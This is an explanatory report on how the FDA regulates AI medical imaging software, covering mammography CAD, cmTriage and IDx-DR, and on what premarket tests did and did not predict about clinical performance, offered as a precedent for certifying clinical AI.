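# Medical imaging regulation as a precedent for certifying clinical AI before release and after updates

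## How the FDA decides which medical software may be sold

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices may be sold in the United States. US law treats a product as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, so software can qualify. The FDA's list of devices that use artificial intelligence (AI) goes back to 1995. About three quarters of the devices on it are for radiology, the specialty that works with X-rays, mammograms and computed tomography (CT) scans.

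A company needs the FDA's permission before it can sell a model that spots a blocked artery on a CT scan. A doctor treating a patient with a blocked artery can ask a chatbot what to do next, and often no regulator has examined the chatbot for that use. This is partly because of what the makers say their products are for, and partly because Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how to judge the risks of devices built on generative AI (models that compose text or images), how to evaluate them before sale and how to monitor them afterwards.

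The record of imaging regulation can help with the practical side of deciding whether a general AI system should need a certificate before clinics use it, as the CT model does. It can show whether tests before sale predict how a model performs in clinics, how precisely a permission has to describe the product and its use, and what a regulator can do when the maker keeps changing the model. It offers weaker evidence about systems with an open-ended list of tasks, because the typical imaging product does one narrow job.

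### From product to permission

The first question is whether the software is legally a medical device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for Congress, the FDA has authority only over software functions that meet the legal definition of a device, and the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of function from that definition. These include hospital administration, electronic patient records, wellness apps with no link to disease, and programs that only store or display results. The Act also excluded some clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient, if it meets criteria that include letting the clinician independently review the basis for the recommendation.

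If the software is a device, the FDA looks at its intended use, meaning what the maker says about the product's purpose, patients and users. *Classify Your Medical Device*, an FDA guide for manufacturers, gives the example of a scalpel, which is intended to cut tissue. A maker may add a narrower claim, such as making incisions in the cornea, and that can affect how the FDA classifies the scalpel. What a salesperson tells a customer can also count as a claim. Claims matter even more for software because one image model could sort scans, point out lesions or name a disease, and the FDA reviews it for the job the maker claims it does.

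The FDA puts each device in one of three classes according to its intended use and risk. Dental floss is in class I, the lowest-risk class, and condoms are in class II. Every device must meet "general controls", which include registering the product, reporting injuries and running a quality system. Class II devices must also meet "special controls", requirements such as a particular test or warning that the FDA writes for one type of device. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* defines class III devices as those that sustain life, are of substantial importance in preventing harm to health, or present a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury. Most AI-enabled devices so far are in class II.

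A device's class largely determines its route to market. About three quarters of class I device types need no submission. The usual route for class II is 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker picks a predicate, a device already legally on sale, and shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to it. The product must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and data must show that the product is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA usually decides within 90 days and does not inspect the maker's facilities beforehand.

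Class III devices generally need premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding route. The maker must show that the device is safe and effective using evidence about the device itself, which often means clinical trials.

By law, a new kind of device that has no predicate and was not on sale before May 28, 1976 starts in class III, however small its risk. If the risk is low or moderate, the maker can use the De Novo route to ask the FDA to place the device in class I or II, and must propose controls that would make it safe enough. The FDA aims to decide within 150 review days, according to its *De Novo Classification Request*. If it declines, the device stays in class III and cannot be sold unless the maker succeeds with a PMA application or a better De Novo request.

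### Detection, triage and diagnosis

The FDA categorizes radiology software by what its maker claims it does. It has separate categories for detection, triage and diagnosis, and another for products that both detect and diagnose. Detection software marks places on an image that deserve a closer look. Triage software flags a whole examination so that someone reads it sooner. Diagnosis software assesses what a finding is, for instance how likely a lesion is to be cancer.

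The FDA created the category for cancer diagnosis software in July 2017, for a product named QuantX, and the category for triage software in February 2018, according to RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. Ridley's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software* describes the January 2020 order that opened class II to products that detect breast cancer on mammograms, or lung nodules or tooth decay on X-rays.

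Triage software may not highlight a location on the original image or remove a scan from the reading queue. If it misses a stroke, a radiologist still reads the scan in its usual turn. A false alarm can do less obvious harm by pushing another patient's scan down the queue. A detection product that misses a lesion can do more damage, because a radiologist may take the absence of a mark as reassurance, and a wrong diagnosis can lead directly to the wrong treatment. A general chatbot's purpose doesn't impose these limits, so it may rank cases, point out abnormalities and diagnose in a single reply.

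### How a stroke product became the predicate for a mammography product

The triage category began with Viz.ai's ContaCT, which analyzes CT images of the brain's blood vessels and notifies a specialist if it finds signs of a blockage in a large vessel. No predicate existed, so Viz.ai filed a De Novo request in September 2017, and the FDA granted it in February 2018. The FDA's order, *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), added the category and its special controls to federal regulations. These controls require makers to test the software on enough cases from each important subgroup to give a usable performance estimate for each. Makers must also state on the label which patients, users and scanners the product is for and in which situations it may fail.

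In March 2019 the FDA cleared cmTriage, CureMetrix software that flags suspicious mammograms in a radiologist's worklist. Its predicate was ContaCT. A table comparing the two products in the clearance file (FDA, 2019) lists the body part as "Head" for ContaCT and "Breast" for cmTriage, and notes a "Different anatomic site". CureMetrix argued that the differences between the products were minor and raised no new issues of safety or effectiveness, and the FDA found them substantially equivalent.

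Using ContaCT as the predicate made sense because both products sort a queue and leave the reading to a radiologist, so they can go wrong in similar ways. The predicate determined what kind of evidence CureMetrix needed, but the company had to produce that evidence from its own tests because ContaCT's results on strokes were not evidence about breast cancer.

### What the tests measure

CureMetrix ran cmTriage on 1,255 stored mammography exams, 400 with biopsy-confirmed cancers and 855 normal ones with two years of clean follow-up. The results are given as sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that a test flags, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged. Lowering the threshold for a flag increases sensitivity but reduces specificity, because the test catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms.

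The table gives three settings from the clearance file. The last two columns show the expected results of each setting for 10,000 women, 50 of whom have cancer. This is the 0.5% rate that CureMetrix assumed for ordinary screening.

| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exams flagged | Cancers flagged, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 84.4% | 94.0% | about 640 | about 42 |
| Matched to radiologists | 86.9% | 88.5% | about 1,190 | about 43 |
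| Default | 93% | 76.3% | about 2,400 | about 47 |

CureMetrix based its main claim on the middle row. It set the product's sensitivity to the median for US radiologists in a large screening registry, then compared its specificity with the radiologists' median of 88.9%. The product's default setting is the bottom row, so a clinic using it would see far more flags than someone who read only the headline figures would expect.

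The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the software's performance across all possible thresholds in one number. It is the probability that the software scores a randomly chosen cancer exam higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC for cmTriage was 0.951. The AUC is useful for comparing models, but a clinic has to work at one threshold.

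All these figures are estimates from a sample, and a confidence interval shows how far off they might be by chance. If researchers drew many samples and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For a share *p* measured on *n* cases, a common approximation is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With a sensitivity of 0.869 and 400 cancers, that gives 83.6% to 90.2%, the interval in the clearance file. The 855 normal exams don't narrow it, because sensitivity is calculated only from the cancers. A subgroup with only 100 cancers would have an interval twice as wide, which is why the triage rule requires enough cases in each important subgroup rather than only a large total.

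CureMetrix's study was a standalone test, which compared the software's output with a reference answer; no clinician used the product. The cmTriage file reports no reader study, in which clinicians read the same cases with and without the software and researchers measure what changes. CureMetrix measured how fast a result came back (3.35 minutes on average) but not whether radiologists who saw the flags found any cancer sooner. This gap is tolerable for a tool that only reorders a worklist, but it would be serious for software that shows a radiologist where to look, because the outcome then depends on how much the radiologist trusts it.

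Even a good reader study does not show whether patients do better. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and a publication index for studies of the AI devices that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. Only 34 devices had a link to a registered prospective trial, and three had an evaluation of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Such a search will miss some studies, but hardly enough to close so large a gap. FDA authorization of an AI device usually means that the software gives accurate output on test cases, but its effect on patient outcomes is mostly unknown.

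### How many AI devices the FDA has authorized

The FDA updated its list of AI medical devices on September 4, 2026 (*CDRH New*, 2026). The updated list has 1,614 entries and covers decisions through June 29 (IntuitionLabs, *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List*, 2026). *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) gives the same total and two breakdowns: 1,230 devices (76%) are in radiology, and 1,553 (96%) went through 510(k) clearance, compared with 40 De Novo grants and 21 premarket approvals. The list has 42 devices from the two decades through 2015 and 335 from 2025 alone.

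The total is best read as a minimum. The FDA says on the page that hosts the list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, that it finds entries mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and it warns that the list is not comprehensive. The numbers drop quickly outside imaging. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reported on an analysis of 1,430 devices authorized through 2025, which found nine in pathology and none in psychiatry, a field that relies mostly on conversation.

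### Why software strains the system

The Congressional Research Service explained that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and generally wants a new submission when the maker later needs to change it. This procedure suits products that stay the same after review, such as scalpels. But CureMetrix runs its cmTriage model on its cloud servers, and a company with that arrangement can replace the model for every customer overnight. If a maker retrained its model weekly and each version needed a 90-day review, it would have a dozen newer versions ready before the FDA had ruled on the first. Congress eased the problem in 2022 by letting the FDA approve some planned changes in advance.

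Performance also depends on where the software is used, even when the code stays the same. About one third of the cases in CureMetrix's test set were cancers, and at the default setting, roughly 65% of the flags in such a set are correct. In a screening clinic where 0.5% of women have cancer, only about 2% of flags are correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. Equipment matters as well. cmTriage reads only two-dimensional mammograms, and CureMetrix noted in its submission that US clinics were quickly adding three-dimensional imaging. A clinic that switched entirely to 3D could not use the product.

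The FDA has relied on this variability to defend review before sale. A petition asked it to drop the 510(k) requirement, under certain conditions, for the four types of radiology software that detect, triage or diagnose. The agency cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices by that route in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The FDA refused the petition in a letter of April 1, 2026, and published a further notice on the exemption in September. In the letter, it cited uneven performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. It also said that new products still needed review even if it had cleared similar ones before, and it would not accept monitoring by manufacturers in place of that review.

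## Mammography software: what approval did and did not predict

The FDA approved the first software for finding cancer on mammograms, ImageChecker M1000, in 1998 through its most demanding route, premarket approval. US radiologists came to use this kind of software, known as computer-aided detection (CAD), for most screening mammograms. Large studies of everyday practice later found little or no benefit from it.

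### What the FDA approved in 1998

R2 Technology, a Californian company, applied to the FDA in December 1997 for approval of its mammography software, ImageChecker, and received it six months later. The approval order describes a narrow use, in which the radiologist first reads the mammogram as usual and then switches on ImageChecker to mark areas that might deserve a second look.

The FDA (1998) said in a public statement that ImageChecker had raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 of every 100 cancers to almost 88. It estimated that radiologists had simply overlooked about half of the 20 cancers they missed without the software. The agency based the approval on R2's clinical studies, which covered more than 40,000 mammograms, and on the advice of an outside panel. The panel's vote was unanimous, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology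 Panel*.

*Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne, 2000) shows how researchers arrived at such estimates. Burhenne collected 1,083 mammograms that had led to a cancer diagnosis and, in 427 cases, the woman's previous mammograms as well. Panels of radiologists reviewed the earlier images without knowing the outcome and judged that in 115 cases the woman should have been recalled for more tests. CAD software marked the cancer in 89 of the 115. Burhenne concluded that the software could "potentially" have cut the radiologists' misses by 77%.

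That conclusion assumes that a radiologist who sees a correct mark will act on it. Nobody in the study had to pick out the 89 useful marks from the useless ones during a normal day's work. *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection* (2003) describes another test built from 177 missed cancers.

Some radiologists had doubts from the start. In Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998), Edward Sickles, chief of breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, called the $179,500 ImageChecker "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist." R2 had a commercial reason to favor the demanding premarket approval route, because it hoped that rivals would have to follow and that some could not afford to.

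The first results from a working clinic came from Timothy Freer, a radiologist in Plano, Texas. He followed 12,860 women for a year and reported that CAD had helped find 20% more cancers without adversely affecting recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Microcalcifications can’t escape CAD-enhanced mammography*. In studies of this design, a radiologist records a reading, looks at the software's marks and records a second reading, and the gain is the difference between the two. But a radiologist who knows a second look is coming may take less care over the first, which would inflate the measured gain. The study also has no comparison group of women whose radiologist worked without the software.

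### Payment came before the evidence

In 2001 radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) software for less than 5% of US screening mammograms. Congress had already required Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, to cover the software, and in 2002 Medicare increased its payment. By 2008 radiologists used CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. Medicare later paid about $7 per examination and many private insurers paid more than $20, for a total of over $400 million a year.

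FDA approval allowed R2 to sell the software but did not require clinics to buy it. Clinics had a reason to buy it because they were paid for using it, whether or not they found more cancers. Once most clinics had the software, researchers had fewer unaided readings to compare with aided ones.

### What happened in clinics

The best evidence comes from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network that links mammogram records to cancer registries. Researchers can therefore count the cancers that radiologists missed as well as those they found.

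In 2007 researchers published an analysis of 429,345 mammograms taken from 1998 through 2002 of 222,135 women at 43 facilities in Washington, New Hampshire and Colorado. Seven facilities adopted CAD in that period, all of them using ImageChecker. The researchers could compare results at those seven before and after the change, and with results at the 36 facilities that never adopted it.

A larger analysis in 2015 covered 625,625 digital mammograms from 323,973 women. Between 2003 and 2009, 271 radiologists at 66 facilities had read the mammograms, using CAD for 495,818 of them. The table gives the main results of both analyses.

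| Measure | 1998–2002, before CAD | 1998–2002, after CAD | 2003–2009, without CAD | 2003–2009, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls per 100 mammograms | 10.1 | 13.2 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 | not measured | not measured |

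At the seven facilities in the 2007 analysis, CAD increased recalls by three per 100 mammograms and biopsies by 20%, while the number of cancers found hardly changed. The researchers estimated that radiologists would recall 157 more women, and 15 would have a biopsy, for each additional cancer found. But the women screened with CAD had only 156 cancers, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was wide, from 77.3% to 89.4%, and included the 88% that the FDA had announced. The analysis was therefore much stronger evidence that CAD caused extra false alarms than that it had no benefit.

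Later data suggested fewer false alarms than the first analysis implied. NEJM Clinician summarized a study of 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centers, 25 of which used CAD. At the centers that adopted it, the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9% and sensitivity did not change.

The 2015 analysis included 3,159 cancers, enough to test the promised benefit. A rise in sensitivity from 80% to 88% would multiply the ratio of cancers caught to cancers missed by about 1.8. CAD multiplied that ratio by an estimated 0.81 (95% interval 0.60 to 1.10). The two figures use somewhat different definitions of a missed cancer, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

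Radiologists found 1.19 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ per 1,000 mammograms with CAD, compared with 0.95 without it. This condition, in which abnormal cells are confined to the milk ducts, usually progresses much more slowly than invasive cancer. CAD did not help radiologists find more invasive cancers.

Neither analysis was a randomized trial, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not correct for. White women accounted for 83% of the examinations with CAD and 49% of those without it. The researchers adjusted for race, age and time since the last mammogram, but they could not rule out that radiologists used CAD for harder cases. They also compared 107 radiologists' own readings with and without CAD, and found a sensitivity of 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. They advised caution because the result came from a subgroup, and half of these radiologists had used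 CAD for at least 93% of their examinations.

### Why a product could pass its test and not help

Makers include many cancers in their test sets because an ordinary sample would have to be very large. The 2007 researchers calculated that a well-powered study of CAD's effect on sensitivity would need about 750,000 mammograms. A test set rich in cancers can measure sensitivity with far fewer but, as with cmTriage, it makes false alarms look like a smaller problem than they are.

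*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports an experiment in which 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 from women whose cancer appeared after a negative screening. With CAD, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42% of their readings of those women, up from 32%. They also recalled women without cancer in 24% of readings, up from 17%. In the experiment, this amounted to two additional false alarms for each additional cancer caught. If the same changes occurred among 10,000 women of whom 50 had cancer, radiologists would catch about five more cancers and raise about 690 more false alarms, or roughly 140 for each additional cancer. Rates in a clinic would differ, but the 2007 estimate from real facilities was of the same order of magnitude.

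Radiologists also behave differently in a test, because they know that many of the cases contain cancer and that no patient's care depends on their answer. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a review of 16 studies of newer AI. In that review, when radiologists read mammograms for a study, the AI did better, with an AUC of 0.87 compared with 0.81. When researchers used radiologists' readings from routine screening, the AI and the radiologists did about equally well. Part of the AI's apparent lead probably came from radiologists performing worse in the laboratory than at work.

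The marks can change how a radiologist reads. ImageChecker's instructions called for a full reading first, but a hurried radiologist could skim the image and rely on the marks. In one large reader study, radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had not marked it. This is dangerous when the software misses many cancers. In the experiment with 120 cases, CAD marked the cancer site in only 16 of the 31 women with cancer.

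The same software put marks on 82% of the cases without cancer. Even on the most optimistic estimate of CAD's benefit, a radiologist screening 1,000 women would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find one cancer they would otherwise have missed. A radiologist who dismisses so many false marks will probably dismiss some correct ones too.

A standalone test of mammography software would measure the accuracy of its answers but would not show whether doctors follow the wrong ones or ignore the right ones. The same would be true of a general AI system that advises doctors.

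### The FDA moves the software to a lower risk class

The FDA proposed moving this software from class III to class II in June 2018 and did so by order in January 2020. New products now need 510(k) clearance instead of premarket approval.

FDA relied heavily on these products' record of few reported safety problems. It had approved 11 of them since 1998. According to its *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2018), it knew of three recalls and one adverse-event report across all 11. In the previous ten years it had received no adverse-event reports, and the only recall was of a product that its maker had distributed without approval.

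One commenter asked the FDA to require data from clinics where necessary, so that the agency could compare them with the results submitted before sale. The consortium's researchers had made that comparison for the older software. The FDA declined in *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), saying that it had not required post-market studies in nearly 20 years of regulating these products and had seen no signals that they were necessary. The first statement seems to conflict with beudamed's *P970058 S003*, a copy of an FDA record, which shows that the agency approved a protocol for a post-approval study of ImageChecker in February 1999.

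Under the new rules, the maker must show that the software improves radiologists' performance in the intended population, and the label must describe how they should read with it. Still, a maker can meet the first requirement with a reader study, which has the laboratory problems described above. The FDA also said in its proposal that comparing a new product with its predicate on the same cases may be enough if the two have the same intended use but different technology. A company could then reach the market without observing any radiologist use its product.

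The move to class II may have reduced patients' protection less than it appears to. Premarket approval required more evidence from R2 than class II would have, but most of it was of the same kind, and it did not predict what happened in clinics.

### A randomized trial of newer AI

The software in the consortium's studies is now old, and modern AI is better at telling cancers from harmless spots. The strongest evidence on whether it helps in practice comes from Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022 (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

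In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Swedish screening. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those scored 9 or lower, and two read those scored 10. The trial therefore tested a new way of dividing the work as well as a new product.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last one. They matter because they include the cancers that screening missed. Gommers and colleagues decided in advance that the AI method would pass if its rate was no more than 20% higher than that of standard reading.

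| Outcome | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection figures come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which also found that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

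The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, a difference of about 11 cancers between groups of some 53,000 women each. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI method narrowly passed as no worse than standard reading, but the trial did not establish that it prevents interval cancers.

AI helped radiologists find 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. If all the additional cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about as much as detection rose. Most of the additional cancers must therefore have been ones that would have appeared later or might never have caused trouble. The European panel thought early detection was the better explanation, because most of these cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer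 follow-up would be needed to settle this, and the trial has not shown whether fewer women die.

A standalone test could have shown that the software gives high scores to cancers, but not how much reading time clinics would save, whether radiologists would recall more healthy women, or how many cancers would turn up in the next two years. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran AI on the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and checked whether it located the cancer correctly. Like Burhenne's study two decades before, this test measured the opportunity to detect cancers earlier, while MASAI measured what radiologists did when they used AI.

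The result may not apply in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to save. US radiologists also recall far more women than MASAI's did, about 9 in 100 in the 2015 analysis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports a recall rate of about 2 in 100 in MASAI's interim results.

The software has also changed since the MASAI trial, which used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on stored mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the old version. The update improved mainly on cancers that radiologists were already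 finding. It would also change which women get a second reader under the Swedish scheme, so a clinic that installs it is not using exactly the method the trial tested.

R2 also changed its product. The FDA's file on ImageChecker lists 26 supplements, which are filings to change an approved device or its labeling. The 2007 analysis noted that R2 had updated the software since 2002, but that no known study in ordinary clinics had shown that newer versions found more cancers.

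### What recalls and injury reports can show

Lunde's search showed that few AI devices have had a trial like MASAI. For most of the others, the public evidence of problems comes from recalls, in which a maker corrects or withdraws a product, and adverse-event reports, in which makers or hospitals tell the FDA about possible injuries and malfunctions.

Adverse-event reports may reveal little about how mammography software performs. In the mid-2010s, US clinics performed about 38.8 million mammograms a year. If the consortium's facilities were typical, radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) for about 26 million of them. Yet the FDA had received no adverse-event reports about this class of software in the ten years before its 2018 proposal.

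In the 2015 analysis, 375 women received a cancer diagnosis within a year of a mammogram that a radiologist had read as negative with CAD's help. The software did not necessarily fail in these cases, because radiologists may have dismissed its marks on some of the cancers, and others may have been invisible at the time. But a doctor who sees such a patient later has little reason to suspect the software and no easy way to check. An unnecessary biopsy is even less likely to lead to a report, because false alarms are a normal part of screening. Researchers found the harms only by comparing thousands of readings with and without CAD.

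Comparing the recall counts of devices with more and less clinical testing is also a poor way to judge whether testing makes devices safer. A recall typically follows a fault that someone can identify, such as results that go to the wrong patient's file. If software works as designed but doesn't help anyone, its maker has no such fault to correct. ImageChecker went through clinical studies, an expert panel and the FDA's most demanding review, and its class had few recalls, but the software still did not help radiologists find more invasive cancers.

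Even if researchers found that untested devices had more recalls, the lack of testing might not be the cause. Thousands of hospitals using a product are more likely to find a fault than three hospitals are. Older products have had more time to accumulate recalls, and a large company with a good quality department may find and report faults that a small company would miss. A fair comparison would count recalls per examination and per year on the market, among products that do similar work. The number of examinations would be the hardest figure to get, because the FDA's device list does not record how often each product is used.

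The FDA has drawn different conclusions from monitoring after sale. In 2020 it treated the absence of reports as a reason to relax its rules for CAD software, but in 2026 it refused the exemption petition partly because of the limits of that monitoring.

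## IDx-DR: testing a system that diagnoses without a doctor

Unlike mammography software, which leaves the decision to a radiologist, IDx-DR (now sold as LumineticsCore) works without an eye doctor. It analyzes photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and indicates whether a primary-care clinic should refer the patient to a specialist. When the FDA authorized it in April 2018, it was the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*.

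IDx-DR tests for diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes causes to the retina's blood vessels. Treatment works best early, when patients often have no symptoms. But fewer than half of US patients with diabetes have eye exams as often as guidelines recommend (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*). Clinics that already see these patients for diabetes could test more of them.

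A staff member takes two photographs of each eye with one model of camera, the Topcon NW400, and sends them to the company's server. One algorithm checks whether the images are good enough. If three attempts fail, the staff member widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and tries again. Other algorithms look for signs of disease such as tiny hemorrhages, and the software combines their findings into one of three results:

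- More than mild retinopathy detected: refer the patient to an eye specialist.
- More than mild retinopathy not detected: test again in 12 months.
- Insufficient image quality: no diagnosis.

### The 2017 trial

Unlike CureMetrix, which tested its mammography software on stored images, IDx tested IDx-DR in a prospective trial, which enrolled patients before anyone knew which of them had the disease. From January to July 2017, 10 primary-care practices enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no known retinopathy. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training.

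IDx paid for the trial and designed it with advice from the FDA. A contractor locked the software before the trial began and denied the company access to the software and the results until the trial ended.

The reference diagnosis came from a second set of images. A professional photographer dilated each patient's pupils and used a different camera to capture more than twice as much of the retina. Three readers at a specialist center in Wisconsin, who did not see the software's results, graded these photographs on a standard severity scale, and the majority decided the grade. A patient counted as having the disease if either eye reached level 35 on the scale or had significant swelling near the center of the retina.

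Partway through, the trial began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to include more patients with retinopathy. These recruits made up 101 of the 198 patients with the disease in the final analysis.

| Measure | Correct results | Estimate | 95% interval | Target | Level to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 85% | 75% |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 82.5% | 77.5% |

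The estimates differ slightly from the raw counts because they come from a statistical model, which also corrected specificity for the extra recruitment.

Abràmoff and colleagues reported that the software exceeded its targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. However, the trial formally tested only whether sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%. The confidence interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%, so the trial gives strong evidence that sensitivity is above 75% but does not establish that it is above 85%. The whole interval for specificity is above the 82.5% target.

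The software flagged all 16 patients with the most advanced form of retinopathy. A separate scan of retinal thickness showed swelling in the central retina of 19 patients, and the software missed three of them.

An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues gave several likely reasons for the drop to 87%. In the laboratory, experts had set the reference answer using the same images that the software analyzed, while the trial's readers had better images and could find disease that the software's photographs did not show. Novices also took the trial's images, and its patients were less selected. A regulator who relied on the laboratory result would have expected the software to miss 3 in 100 patients with the disease instead of about 13.

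Ophthalmologists also missed cases in earlier studies that used the same grading standard. When they examined patients directly, their average sensitivities were 33%, 34% and 73%. But no ophthalmologist examined the trial's patients for comparison, so the trial did not show that IDx-DR is better than an ophthalmologist.

### How the trial counted unusable images

Of the 892 patients who completed the trial's procedures, 40 had no grade from the reading center and another 33 had no diagnosis from the software. The main results leave out all 73. The software gave a diagnosis for 819 of the 852 patients with a grade, or 96.1%.

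A later FDA filing, available in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, recalculated the results with every unusable exam counted as a wrong answer, giving a sensitivity of 85.2% and a specificity of 85.9%. This method is too harsh in one respect, because the label tells clinics to retest or refer any patient who gets no result. If clinics referred all of these patients, the filing's counts imply that about 88% of patients with the disease would be sent to a specialist. So would 14% of patients without the disease, compared with about 10% when unusable exams are excluded.

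### The FDA's decision

IDx had no predicate device, so it used the De Novo route. It applied on January 12, 2018, and three months later the FDA granted the request and placed the device in class II. The decision summary, available in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, explains why the agency considered the risks acceptable. Retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later test may catch a case that the software misses. A false alarm leads to an eye exam, which patients with diabetes should have every year anyway.

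The decision also created a category called "retinal diagnostic software device". Its special controls, listed in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, apply to every later product in the category. Makers must test the software under the conditions in which clinics will use it, and measure how much results vary with the operator and the camera. They must provide a training program and show how it affects users' performance. They must also write a protocol describing the level of technical change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The rule sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity, so the FDA judges those for each product.

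To measure variation, IDx had three operators photograph 24 patients ten times each, using two cameras of the same model. The software gave 23 patients the same answer every time, apart from a few unusable image sets. The other patient got one positive result and nine negative ones.

Another special control requires a warning not to use the software to look for other diseases. In the trial, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag six of them. IDx-DR tests only for retinopathy, so these were not errors. But a patient could easily take a negative result to mean that their eyes are healthy, so the label says that people with diabetes still need glaucoma screening.

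### What a positive result means in a new population

A clinic that receives a positive result needs to know how likely the patient is to have the disease. This probability is the positive predictive value (PPV). As with cmTriage's flags, it depends on how common the disease is among the people tested:

PPV = *T* / (*T* + *F*)

*T* is the share of all patients who get a true positive result, which equals sensitivity × disease rate. *F* is the share who get a false positive result, which equals (1 − specificity) × (1 − disease rate).

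In the trial, about 24% of patients had the disease. With a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, the proportion of all patients who are true positives (*T*) is 0.872 × 0.24 = 0.209, and the proportion who are false positives (*F*) is 0.093 × 0.76 = 0.071. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive results that are correct, is 0.209 / 0.280, or about 75%. If only 10% of patients have the disease, *T* falls to 0.087 and *F* rises to 0.084, so the PPV is about 51%.

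| Per 1,000 patients tested | Disease rate 24% | Disease rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct referrals | 209 | 87 |
| Unnecessary referrals | 71 | 84 |
| Missed cases | 31 | 13 |
| PPV | 75% | 51% |
| Negative results that are correct | 96% | 98% |

The FDA's summary gives a positive predictive value (PPV) of 72.7%, calculated from the raw counts. Even that figure is probably too high for an ordinary clinic, because the trial's extra recruitment raised the share of patients with the disease. Among the 500 patients who joined without it, 97 (19%) had the disease, and at that rate the PPV would be about 69%.

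A certified system can therefore produce many more unnecessary referrals per case found when it is used in a new population. A town with few eye specialists might struggle to handle the extra referrals. If the certificate gives sensitivity and specificity, a clinic that knows roughly how common the disease is among its patients can estimate its own positive predictive value (PPV).

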